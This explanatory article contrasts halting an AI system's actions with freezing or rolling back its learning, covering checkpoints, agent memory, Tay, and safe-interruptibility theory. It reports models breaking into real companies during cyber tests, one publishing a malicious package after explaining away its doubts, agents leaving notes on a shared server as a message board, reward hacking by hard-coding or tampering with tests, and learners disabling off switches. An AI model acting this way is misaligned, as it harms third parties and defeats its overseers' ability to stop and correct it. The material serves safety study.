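# Pausing an AI system's learning versus stopping its actions

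## How does pausing an AI system's learning differ from stopping its actions?

Pausing an AI system's learning keeps the system from changing in response to new experience, while stopping its actions keeps its outputs from having any effect. When a system misbehaves, its operators can do either or both, and people tend to call either one "a pause". OpenAI did both in the summer of 2026, after some of its models had broken into outside computer systems during internal tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped actions by no longer running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It paused learning by suspending one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release.

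### Weights, training steps and checkpoints

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, describes the weights as the strengths of the connections in a network, each controlling how much the activity of one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network responds usefully.

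One such adjustment is a training step. The training program gives the model an example, measures the error in its output, and calculates for every weight which way a small change would reduce that error. Then it makes the change:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Δₜ

θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, and Δₜ stands for the update. In the simplest method, the update is a small step in the calculated direction, and a number called the learning rate sets its size. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch, uses a toy image classifier with 62,006 adjustable numbers and a learning rate of 0.001. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion adjustable numbers, according to the estimate Transformer gives.

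A weight checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. The weights are enough to run the model again. Inkawhich explains that to resume training, an engineer must also save the state of the optimiser, the part of the program that works out each update and keeps some record of earlier ones. Engineers often add the position in the training schedule and the latest error, and the resulting file is often two to three times the size of the model alone. To load a checkpoint, an engineer builds a network of the same shape and copies the saved weights into it.

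Preserving a model's current weights before further training requires a copy. In PyTorch, `state_dict()` returns references to the live weights, so if an engineer assigns the result to a variable named "best model" and continues training, the weights in that variable will change too.

### From a model to an agent

On its own, a model only turns text into text. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents build up capabilities, calls the model stateless, meaning that it retains nothing between calls and starts each one from whatever the surrounding software puts in its prompt. That software, called the harness, turns the model into an agent. It assembles the context (the text the model can work from at that moment, which has a size limit) and lists the tools the model may call. The model proposes a step, such as running a command or sending a message. The harness checks permissions, executes the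 step, adds the result to the context and calls the model again for the next step.

Some of what enters the context comes from earlier sessions. *Memorix* (2026), which covers memory in coding agents, describes several ways it gets there. Rule files, which hold a project's conventions and safety limits, load in full before the loop starts. Ordinary workspace files enter only when the agent opens them. Many agents also keep a persistent memory of notes and summaries, which the harness searches for relevant entries.

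Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, write an agent's output as a function of its weights, its current input and what it retrieves from memory, and *From Storage to Experience* (2026), another survey of the field, gives nearly the same formula. With the tools written out as well, it becomes:

a ∼ π(θ, c, m, T)

An agent draws its next action, a, from a set of probabilities, π, that depends on the weights θ, the current context c, the material m that the harness has retrieved from persistent memory, and the available tools T. T is a separate variable because an operator can remove a tool without changing anything else. Jiang and colleagues stress that memory affects behaviour through retrieval and does not change θ. An agent can therefore behave differently from one day to the next even if its weights stay the same.

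### Halt, freeze and weight rollback

To stop an AI system's actions, the operator ends a run, blocks a tool call, revokes a credential or takes the model offline, so that its outputs stop taking effect. A halt can cover a single task or a whole service. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a research synthesis from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends kill switches at the level of the task, the session and the system. The halt itself does not change the model's weights or stored memory.

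A freeze sets every further update Δ to zero, so that θₜ₊₁ = θₜ for as long as the freeze lasts, though the system may go on acting. It has to zero the update itself, not just the error signal behind it, because many optimisers use momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next (90 per cent in the tutorial's example). If only the error signal were zeroed, the weights would keep moving for a while. The word "freeze" on its own refers to weights. Freezing an agent's memory means making the store read-only, which is a separate control.

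A weight rollback replaces the current weights θₜ with θₖ, the weights from an earlier checkpoint. This removes everything training added to the weights between steps k and t, whether wanted or not. It leaves the context, memory store and tools unchanged, and it doesn't undo emails the agent has already sent. Training continues from θₖ unless the weights are also frozen.

### When acting is how the model learns

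In one important kind of training, the two pauses are hard to pull apart. Reinforcement learning (RL) has a model try tasks and adjusts it towards whatever earned a high score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the environment in which the model does this as a pair of functions: one takes the model's action and returns the new state of things, the other returns a reward. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) spells out the case of a model with tools. The model receives a question and alternates between reasoning and acting. Each tool call returns an observation, which joins the context, and a final answer ends the run. The reward R(y) belongs to the whole run y and depends on whether the final answer is correct. Training looks for the weights that make the average reward as high as possible:

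J(θ) = E[R(y)]

Reinforcement learning (RL) averages rewards over the training questions and the model's own attempts at them, so it depends on those attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method that *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) outlines, compares the rewards within a group of attempts and shifts the weights towards those that did better than the rest. If the attempts stop, there are no observations, final answers or rewards to compare, so learning stops too. When OpenAI suspended RL training for two weeks, the models in question stopped changing and also stopped acting in their training environments.

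Stopping an AI system's actions does not always stop its learning, because the model can also be trained on stored runs. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* distinguishes online training, where the model interacts directly with the environment, from offline training on a fixed dataset of earlier interactions. An operator could shut down every live run while an offline training job continued to change the model's weights.

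After release, an AI system normally keeps acting but no longer learns. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual sequence as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and then deploying it, so the weights stay fixed during conversations with users until the developer releases a new version. Pausing learning in such a product therefore changes nothing, and taking it offline stops its actions without interrupting any training. A company can also treat its internal and released models differently. In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-using runs of its newest models after another incident, while ChatGPT and the public API kept working, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in a Beijing business daily. OpenAI also decided to start a new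 training run rather than resume the affected one. A resumed run would have started from weights that the old run had already shaped.

Habits learned in training can carry over into use. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the example of a model that learns to hard-code tests during reinforcement learning and then does the same in real work. Tests check code on a few sample inputs, and a model that hard-codes them writes a program that returns the expected answers for those inputs but doesn't solve the problem for any others. Suppose an operator catches a coding agent doing this. A halt stops the agent from submitting more such programs, but a new session started from the same weights will have the same habit. A freeze during training keeps later steps from strengthening the habit but doesn't remove it. A weight rollback restores weights from before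 the habit appeared, if a checkpoint that old exists, but it doesn't remove the sham programs already in customers' code.

### Where learned state can sit

So far "learning" has mostly meant changes to weights, and some researchers would keep it that way. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) sorts techniques by whether they change the weights or only the context, and argues against evaluating a store of notes as learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view, that an agent can take in feedback, refine its strategies and resolve conflicts in its knowledge through memory alone, without changes to the base model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) examines such agents, which learn from feedback during ordinary use while their weights stay fixed. For builders the distinction is mostly practical. Chase's *Continual learning for AI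 agents* (2026), written for the agent-software company LangChain, lists three layers at which an agent can learn: the model, the harness and the context. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how developers once improved systems mainly by changing the model, but came to put more of the capability outside the weights.

"Learned state" here means anything carried over from past experience that changes later behaviour, wherever it is stored. If a note from last month changes what an agent does tomorrow, an operator trying to remove a bad behaviour has to deal with that note, whether or not it counts as "learning".

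Even a model's weights can be in more than one place. A popular technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds a small set of new, trainable weights, called an adapter, to a base model that stays fixed. Transformer compares the adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and says one such adapter is about the size of a short iPhone video. A developer can therefore truthfully report that the base model is frozen while its adapter keeps learning.

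Shared services are a less obvious place for an AI system to store information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents in training that wrote files to an internal server meant for distributing software packages. Typically, one agent left a note there as external memory, and other agents found it and began using the server as a message board. The notes disappeared when OpenAI's security team rebuilt the server for other reasons. The company later took the separate step of quarantining the weights of the model chiefly responsible.

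What a model has learned can also pass into other models. Anthropic mentions that some of the training data for Claude Mythos Preview came from transcripts of previous models. Rolling back an older model does not change a newer one that has already trained on its output.

| Where it sits | How it gets there | What a freeze would require | What a restoration would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training steps | Setting every update to zero | Loading an earlier weight checkpoint |
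| Add-on adapters | Training steps on a small set of extra weights | Stopping the adapter's updates as well as the base model's | Loading an earlier copy of the adapter, or detaching it |
| Current context | Instructions, messages and tool results pile up during a session | Adding nothing more to the session | Opening a new session, or returning the conversation to an earlier point |
| Persistent memory | The agent or its harness writes notes and summaries | Making the store read-only | Loading an earlier copy of the store, or deleting later entries |
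| Files and code the agent wrote | Tool calls create scripts, rule files and saved procedures | Withdrawing write access | Returning the workspace to an earlier snapshot, and finding copies elsewhere |
| Shared services | Agents leave material where other agents can read it | Withdrawing write access from every agent that uses the service | Cleaning or rebuilding the service |
| Other models trained on its output | Developers put its transcripts into training data | Keeping its output out of further training | Rolling those models back as well, or retraining them without the material |

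A weight rollback reaches the first row, and the second if the operator remembers the adapter.

### Weight checkpoints and agent checkpoints

For several of the other rows, engineers have a different tool that they also call checkpoint and rollback. An agent checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's working state, kept so that a long task that fails halfway doesn't have to start again. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 enterprise survey in which 79 per cent of respondents had reversed something an agent did. The paper examines twelve systems that save and restore agents and sorts them by what they restore.

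Some systems save only the state that the agent framework manages. LangGraph, for instance, records the conversation, intermediate results and pending tasks after each round of steps. If a user returns to an earlier point, it reruns the later steps, including tool calls. Coding agents more often save project files. Cline, for example, lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. The most inclusive systems copy a whole virtual machine. A snapshot from the cloud service E2B contains the file system and working memory, including the running programs.

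Restoring an agent checkpoint does not change the model's weights. The harness calls the model from outside, so the next call uses the same weights as before. A weight rollback replaces the weights but leaves the conversation, the files and the virtual machine unchanged. Singapore AISI uses "rollback" in another sense when it recommends "rollback capabilities for consequential actions", which means reversing the action itself, such as a payment.

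Wu and colleagues treat an agent system as a set of components, each with its own changing state, and call the components that a checkpoint covers its recovery boundary. Restoring the checkpoint returns everything inside the boundary to its saved state. A component outside it may keep its current state, restart from an earlier one or get its contents from another source. The agent can therefore resume with a combination of states that never existed at the same time, which can create security failures of its own. Mailboxes, payment systems and remote databases belong to what Wu and colleagues call the outside world, which restoring a checkpoint does not change, even if the checkpoint covers every component of the agent system.

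## What does each intervention protect against?

When an AI system misbehaves, halting its actions ends the harm it is doing, freezing its learning keeps a bad habit from getting stronger, and rolling back its weights can remove a habit it has already learned. None of these undoes harm already done.

| Kind of harm | Halt | Freeze | Weight rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in progress | Ends it until someone restarts the system | No effect | Ends it only if recent learning caused it, and only once the restored model has taken over |
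| Bad habit still forming | Interrupts it only if the model learns from the actions that stopped | Keeps the habit at its present strength | Removes what has formed, but the same training can form it again |
| Bad habit already learned | Keeps it from showing until restart | Preserves it | Removes it if an early enough checkpoint exists, along with any good learning since |
| Harm already done | Keeps the total from growing, repairs nothing | Repairs nothing | Repairs nothing |

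A halt ends harm in progress if the operator stops every running copy. A freeze stops only the learning, so an agent that is sending abusive messages will keep sending them. A weight rollback takes longer than a halt because the operator has to choose a checkpoint, load it and switch users to it. The current model may keep acting in the meantime. A rollback also works only if the problem came from something the model learned after that checkpoint. If the cause is a careless prompt or an open network connection, the older weights may well behave the same way.

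A halt stops a habit from developing further only if the model is learning from its own live attempts rather than from stored runs. A freeze works in both cases. A weight rollback also removes the part of the habit that has already formed, but the model will probably relearn it if training resumes with the same tasks and rewards.

Once a model has learned a bad habit, as the coding agent learned to hard-code tests, neither a halt nor a freeze removes it. A freeze also prevents further training, which is one way to correct the habit. A weight rollback can remove the habit, as long as no trace of it remains in the agent's memory or files.

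A halt stops the agent from adding to harm it has already done, but does not undo that harm. If the agent made a wrongful payment, somebody still has to reverse it. Some effects also continue without the agent. For example, a program it published online can keep running on other people's computers long after the agent has stopped.

### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to decide on refund requests. Every night, a training job updates the agent's weights from that day's conversations, with customers' ratings as the reward. On day 3 the agent learns to grant refunds to people who aren't entitled to them, because those people give it excellent ratings. It starts granting 10 wrongful refunds an hour. The staff notice 48 hours later, after 480 of them, and expect to need another 24 hours to work out what happened.

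If the staff halt the agent, it makes no more wrongful refunds during those 24 hours. Customers with legitimate requests have to wait, and the agent will go back to making 10 wrongful refunds an hour when it restarts. The staff also need to check the nightly training job. If it still runs, it will train the model on the last day's conversations, including up to 240 wrongful refunds with excellent ratings, and the agent may make wrongful refunds even more often after it restarts.

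If the staff freeze the weights but leave the agent running, it continues to make 10 wrongful refunds an hour. That is better than letting the rate climb, but the agent makes another 240 while the staff investigate, for a total of 720.

If they return to the checkpoint from day 2, the agent loses the habit, along with anything useful it has learned since, such as how to recognise a new kind of delivery complaint. The 480 refunds remain paid. If the nightly updates resume with the same ratings as the reward, the agent is likely to learn the habit again.

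It makes sense to combine the interventions by halting the agent, stopping the training job, restoring the day 2 weights, and changing the reward so that a rating counts only when the refund followed the shop's policy. The agent can then restart, and the accounts department can decide which of the 480 refunds to pursue. Real developers also have to deal with the cause. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when the company undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, it changed its training environments so that the model would not learn the same habits again.

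### When there is no learning to freeze

Unlike the refund agent, many systems do harm when their weights are already fixed, so a freeze would achieve nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three such cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three organisations in all. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test that involves breaking into a fictional company's machine to find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The evaluations measured the models without training them, so there were no updates for a freeze to stop.

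In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach its fictional target and found a real company with nearly the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model recognised at some point that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real, but that may have been luck, because the same model backed away only about one time in twenty when Anthropic later replayed the run from that point.

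Claude Mythos 5 caused the remaining incident. It had read that employees of the fictional company installed a certain software package, which did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model published a malicious package under that name for its target to install. Fifteen real systems installed it instead. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

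A halt could have prevented this. The run lasted 1,881 actions, by Anthropic's count. The model reached the internet at about action 30, had settled on its plan by action 69, and published the package around action 1,400. Anyone watching would have had more than 1,300 actions to end the run, but nobody was monitoring it in real time. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, but the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The halt therefore protected other organisations from later runs but came too late for the three already affected. Anthropic had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. Ending the Mythos 5 run after publication would not have withdrawn the package, which PyPI's own security systems removed in less than an hour.

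Mythos 5's behaviour changed during the run even though its weights were fixed. Anthropic's researchers went back to the saved run and asked the model at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. Over the run, the context had filled up with the model's own earlier steps and reasoning. Ending the session would have cleared that context, but freezing the weights would not.

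Telling the model to stop is also less reliable than having the surrounding software halt it, because a software halt does not depend on the model's compliance. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope made it stop 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between.

### What caused the Claude incidents

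In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. It withdrew that judgment in a longer assessment in September, which also added a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

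The open internet connection was still the immediate cause, and the company thinks that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But it also found two faults in the models. One, which it calls biased reasoning, was that the models read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its tool calls one at a time, judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. The other was recklessness, meaning that the models tended to keep working at the task even when this could do harm.

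Anthropic examined its training and found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. Milder forms of it occurred during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the training does not seem to have rewarded them consistently. The choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it could earn the reward only by accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The company released the other version, mainly because employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake.

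Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 suggest that a freeze or a weight rollback could have left the model worse. Anthropic scored several versions for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. A checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning averaged about 5.2. The finished model, trained further from that checkpoint, averaged about 4.1, and a version trained from the same checkpoint with more of the alignment tasks averaged about 2.8. An AI grader assigned the scores in simulated scenarios, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, going back to the midpoint would have restored a model with more of the fault, and the largest improvement came from more training of a different kind. A weight rollback can remove a fault that arose during training, but it can't supply something the model had not yet learned.

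### Tay: learned or repeated?

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual historical example of a system that learned bad behaviour from its users. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a 19-year-old American, intending it to improve through conversation. Users deliberately got it to say offensive things. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and apologised on its blog in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

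How much of this Tay had learned is much less clear than the usual story suggests. Tay would repeat a sentence if a user wrote "repeat after me". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had written, although some of the stranger ones came unprompted. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) gives more weight to learning, and describes the command as a vulnerability through which Tay also added the phrases to its vocabulary. The evidence for that is thin, because the surviving screenshots of repeated phrases mostly show Tay posting them straight after the command, and it's hard to find a clear case of one reappearing later in a different conversation.

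Some of Tay's output may also have come from the data it was built on. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* points out that Microsoft had built Tay's speech on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians before any Twitter user spoke to it. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, without being told to repeat it, that it "was made up". That answer could have come from the original data, the day's conversations or both. The public evidence shows that a good part of the worst output was repetition on request, but it isn't enough to estimate a percentage.

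The right intervention depends on where the harmful output comes from. Freezing Tay's learning at launch would have kept it from picking up anything from its users, but the repeat command would still have worked. Restoring the launch version afterwards would have removed whatever Tay had learned that day but left the command and the original data in place. To stop the repetition, Microsoft had to disable the command or take Tay offline.

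Taking Tay offline worked only while it stayed offline. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop and tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again. The company had also deleted offensive tweets during the original episode, but users had already saved and shared screenshots.

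### What a halt can cost

A halt can leave a task half done. If the refund agent stops after marking an order as refunded but before sending the money, the shop's records are wrong and the customer is still owed the money. Claude Opus 4.6 got into a similar position in the January incident. According to Anthropic, the model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. A halt at that moment would have left the conflict for somebody else to fix. That is harmless in a test environment, but on a company's live network it could take a working machine out of service.

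In this case, failing to stop the model was worse than stopping it would have been. The model recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to abort it, but an error in Anthropic's testing software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times, then looked for other ways to finish the exercise and broke into an outside party's machine. Operators need to test both whether a stop command works and what state it leaves behind.

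A halt can also remove a service that people need. Anthropic found an example when it checked whether the safeguards on its released models would have caught the three July incidents. Its cyber classifiers, which look for signs of hacking and end a session after a single flagged turn, would have stopped all three, as they flagged more than 40 per cent of the model's turns in each. But many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet, when it was still doing the exercise as intended, and the exercise's instructions alone were enough to trigger the classifiers. The test could not have taken place with these safeguards switched on. Anthropic uses such tests to learn what a model can do and to design safeguards for its release, so a halt this broad also has a safety drawback.

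A narrower halt interferes less with legitimate work, but it can miss more. Anthropic's coding product has an automatic mode that blocks individual actions and lets the agent continue. Anthropic estimates that this mode would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's, possibly because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. When blocked, Mythos 5 often tried something similar by another route. In the few replays Anthropic ran, these attempts were fairly simple and met further blocks, so the company expects the mode would have stopped the attack.

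### What a freeze can cost

A freeze prevents good learning as well as bad. On the same 10-point scale for biased reasoning, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 an average score of about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning and about 1.7 late in the run. If Anthropic had frozen the weights early and released that model, it would have kept a fault that later training largely removed. An operator who freezes a model because of one bad habit may also preserve several others that further training would have removed.

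A frozen model also becomes outdated as the world changes. The refund agent would keep applying last year's returns policy until somebody updated its instructions or its weights. Something similar happened in the Mythos 5 incident. The model noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", but by Anthropic's account it then talked itself out of the concern. It did not recognise the issuers of the security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. In a later simulated test, a Claude model similarly reasoned that the real year was 2025, so an environment dated August 2026 could not be real.

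A model's knowledge largely ends with its training data, and a model that mistakes that endpoint for the present will treat evidence of the actual present as suspicious. How much this contributed to the Mythos 5 attack is uncertain. The model explained away many other signs that its surroundings were real, so the date may have been more a justification for continuing than the reason it continued. An operator can give the model the correct date with a line in the prompt, so fixing this kind of problem doesn't necessarily require unfreezing the weights. Updating the model on everything else that has changed since training is harder, because the operator first has to know which of its assumptions are out of date.

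## Can stopping a system change what it learns?

Stopping a system can change what it learns if it is still learning when it is stopped. If its rewards drop every time the operator steps in, it may learn to avoid situations where that happens, or to keep the operator from stepping in at all, for example by disabling the off button. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

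Freezing a system's weights before any halt prevents the halt from changing what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong point out that an engineer could let a learner finish training undisturbed and interrupt it only afterwards. Most released language models already have frozen weights. The problem is harder to avoid when operators have to stop a system that is still training.

### The definition of safe interruptibility

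Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's own behaviour. Normally the learner follows its policy π, which gives the probability of each action. During an interruption it follows an interruption policy, π_INT, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. An initiation function I(h) gives the probability that an interruption is due after the history h, and an upper limit uₜ (θₜ in their notation) caps how often it takes effect. The resulting behaviour is a mixture:

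INT(π)(a | h) = uₜ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − uₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

If the operator presses the button every time and the limit is 0.9, the learner obeys nine times in ten and otherwise follows its own policy.

The limit exists because a learner has to try an action to find out how much reward it brings. If the operator always turned the robot back at the door, the robot would never learn that carrying boxes earns more reward. The limit must rise towards 1, so that the button eventually works every time. One schedule that satisfies the proofs is uₜ = 1 − k/√n, where n counts the learner's visits to its current situation and k is a constant between 0 and 1. With k = 1, the button fails one time in ten on the 100th visit and one time in a hundred on the 10,000th. The button therefore fails most often early in training, when the learner is least competent. A smaller k makes failures rarer but slows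 exploration. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the limit could rise faster.

A learner is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, there is a series of limits rising to 1 under which

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0

Here hₜ is the history the learner has built up while being interrupted. V* is the reward the best possible policy would collect from that point on if no more interruptions came, and V^π is what the learner's own policy would collect under the same condition. Interruptions may have made the learner's history unusual, but it ends up acting as well as if there would never be another one. A weaker version of the definition requires only the average gap between the two values to shrink to zero.

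### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard RL algorithms. Both keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a, which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action there. They usually choose the action with the highest entry and occasionally try a random one. After each step, they mix new evidence into the entry for the action just taken:

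Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

The learner has just received the reward r and arrived in situation s′. The learning rate α sets how much the new evidence counts, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the highest entry for any action a′ available in s′. Sarsa uses the entry for the action the learner actually takes next, even if the operator forced it.

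Suppose a robot can choose between two routes. Route Y always gives a reward of 0.7. Route X leads to a junction where going forward earns 1 and turning back earns 0, and the operator forces the robot to turn back half the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is 1, the robot does not explore at random, and it already knows the rewards for both actions at the junction.

If α is 0.1 and the current estimate for route X is 0.8, one forced turn lowers Sarsa's estimate to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72. A second lowers it to about 0.65, which is below the value of route Y, so the robot switches to Y. Over many trips, Sarsa's estimate for X would approach 0.5, the average outcome there. With Q-learning, the same forced turn raises the estimate to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, because going forward is still the best action at the junction. The estimate approaches 1, so the robot keeps taking route X.

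Because this robot does not take the operator into account, it earns 0.5 per trip while the forced turns continue, when it could earn 0.7. If the turns end, it earns 1 immediately, whereas the Sarsa robot stays on route Y until it discovers through random exploration that X has improved.

Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. In the variant Orseau and Armstrong call Safe-Sarsa, the update draws a′ from the learner's own policy instead of using the action the operator imposed. At the junction, that policy would go forward, so the estimate for X approaches 1 here too.

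### Recording a stop as an override or as part of the world

The operator's stops leave Q-learning's values unchanged only if the training program records the action the robot actually took. In the example, the program records a forced turn as "turned back, earned 0". If it recorded the robot's intended action instead, half the entries would read "went forward, earned 0". Q-learning would then value going forward at 0.5 and avoid route X, as Sarsa does.

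Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested four algorithms on two small grid puzzles that call for opposite responses to having actions changed. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the learner can collect a small reward by drinking whisky, which makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, because they ignored changes to their actions in both puzzles. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get the right behaviour in both puzzles by recording the drunken moves as part of the environment and the supervisor's stops as overrides.

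A third experiment shows how much the algorithm matters when the reward is faulty. The learner could do a task in a simulation, where honest work earned 0 points and cheating earned 1, or in reality, where they earned 2 and 3. If it chose reality, a supervisor first checked its policy in the simulation and, if it cheated there, aborted the real task with a 3-point penalty. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa cheated openly and got caught repeatedly. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where no supervisor would intervene, and cheated there. The evolution strategy worked honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality, which earned the most. All 100 training runs gave the same pattern. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa, which earned the least, are preferable because their failures make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

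### Several learners and discarded experience

When several systems learn together, one can learn from the interruptions of another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn rewards for speed and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. Adam's brakes still work, but he can't safely use them if there is snow on the road.

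The 2016 definition doesn't fit this case, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other car is learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues look at individual updates instead. Their definition has two requirements: the learners must keep trying every action in every situation, and the frequency of interruptions must not affect what a learner learns from a given situation and action. Learners that can see everyone's actions meet the second requirement with an update rule such as Q-learning's, but learners that see only their own actions do not. For example, suppose two learners each pick 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. The second learner prefers 1 but picks at random a fifth of the time, so it picks 0 in 10 per cent of rounds. If an operator forces it to pick 1 in half of all rounds, that falls to 5 per cent. The first learner can't see the second's actions, so it observes only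 that picking 0 earns a point half as often as before.

Their remedy is to signal every learner after any step in which an operator interrupted one of them, and to leave that step out of the learning. In effect, this freezes learning only for as long as the interruption lasts.

Discarding experience introduces its own bias if the decision to interrupt depends on how the step turns out. For example, one trip in ten on a route might lead to a collision, and an operator might press the stop button whenever a collision begins. If the training program discards those trips, the system learns only from the safe ones and treats the route as harmless. El Mhamdi and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming that, given the situation and the actions, the outcome does not affect whether an interruption occurs. A human supervisor who stops a system because something is going wrong will often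 break that assumption.

### Ending a language model's training run

These proofs cover learners with a finite table of situations and actions. A language model has no such table, and methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization adjust its policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. One reason for doubt is that this training favours whatever raises the reward for the whole run, as the evolution strategy did. Also, when software blocks a tool call, the model's request usually stays in the text, followed by a refusal. That resembles the record "went forward, earned 0", from which even Q-learning would learn to avoid the operator.

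What the model learns from a stop therefore depends on how the training program handles the stopped run. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a programming task. Three are honest, and two of those pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, while the other fails and receives 0. A monitor stops the fourth attempt when the model starts tampering with the tests.

If the program scores the stopped run as zero, the run falls below the group average of 0.5. Training then makes everything in that run less likely, including any sensible work before the tampering. It also favours tampering that the monitor misses, which still scores 1. But if the three honest attempts had all failed, the stopped run's zero would match the group average, and the model would learn nothing from the stop.

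If the program drops the run, it compares the remaining three attempts with one another, and training neither encourages nor discourages the tampering. Masking keeps the run in the group but excludes part of it from the update, for example everything from the flagged action onwards. The run's score still affects how training treats the rest, so a score of zero would discourage the honest beginning of the run without discouraging the tampering.

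Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared penalising flagged attempts with dropping them from training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests, and repeated each setup ten times. Without a monitor, the model ended up cheating in every training run on the standard problems. The monitors were either probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, or larger language models that judged its answers. The monitors assessed finished attempts, but the choice between penalising and dropping is the same for an attempt that a monitor cuts short.

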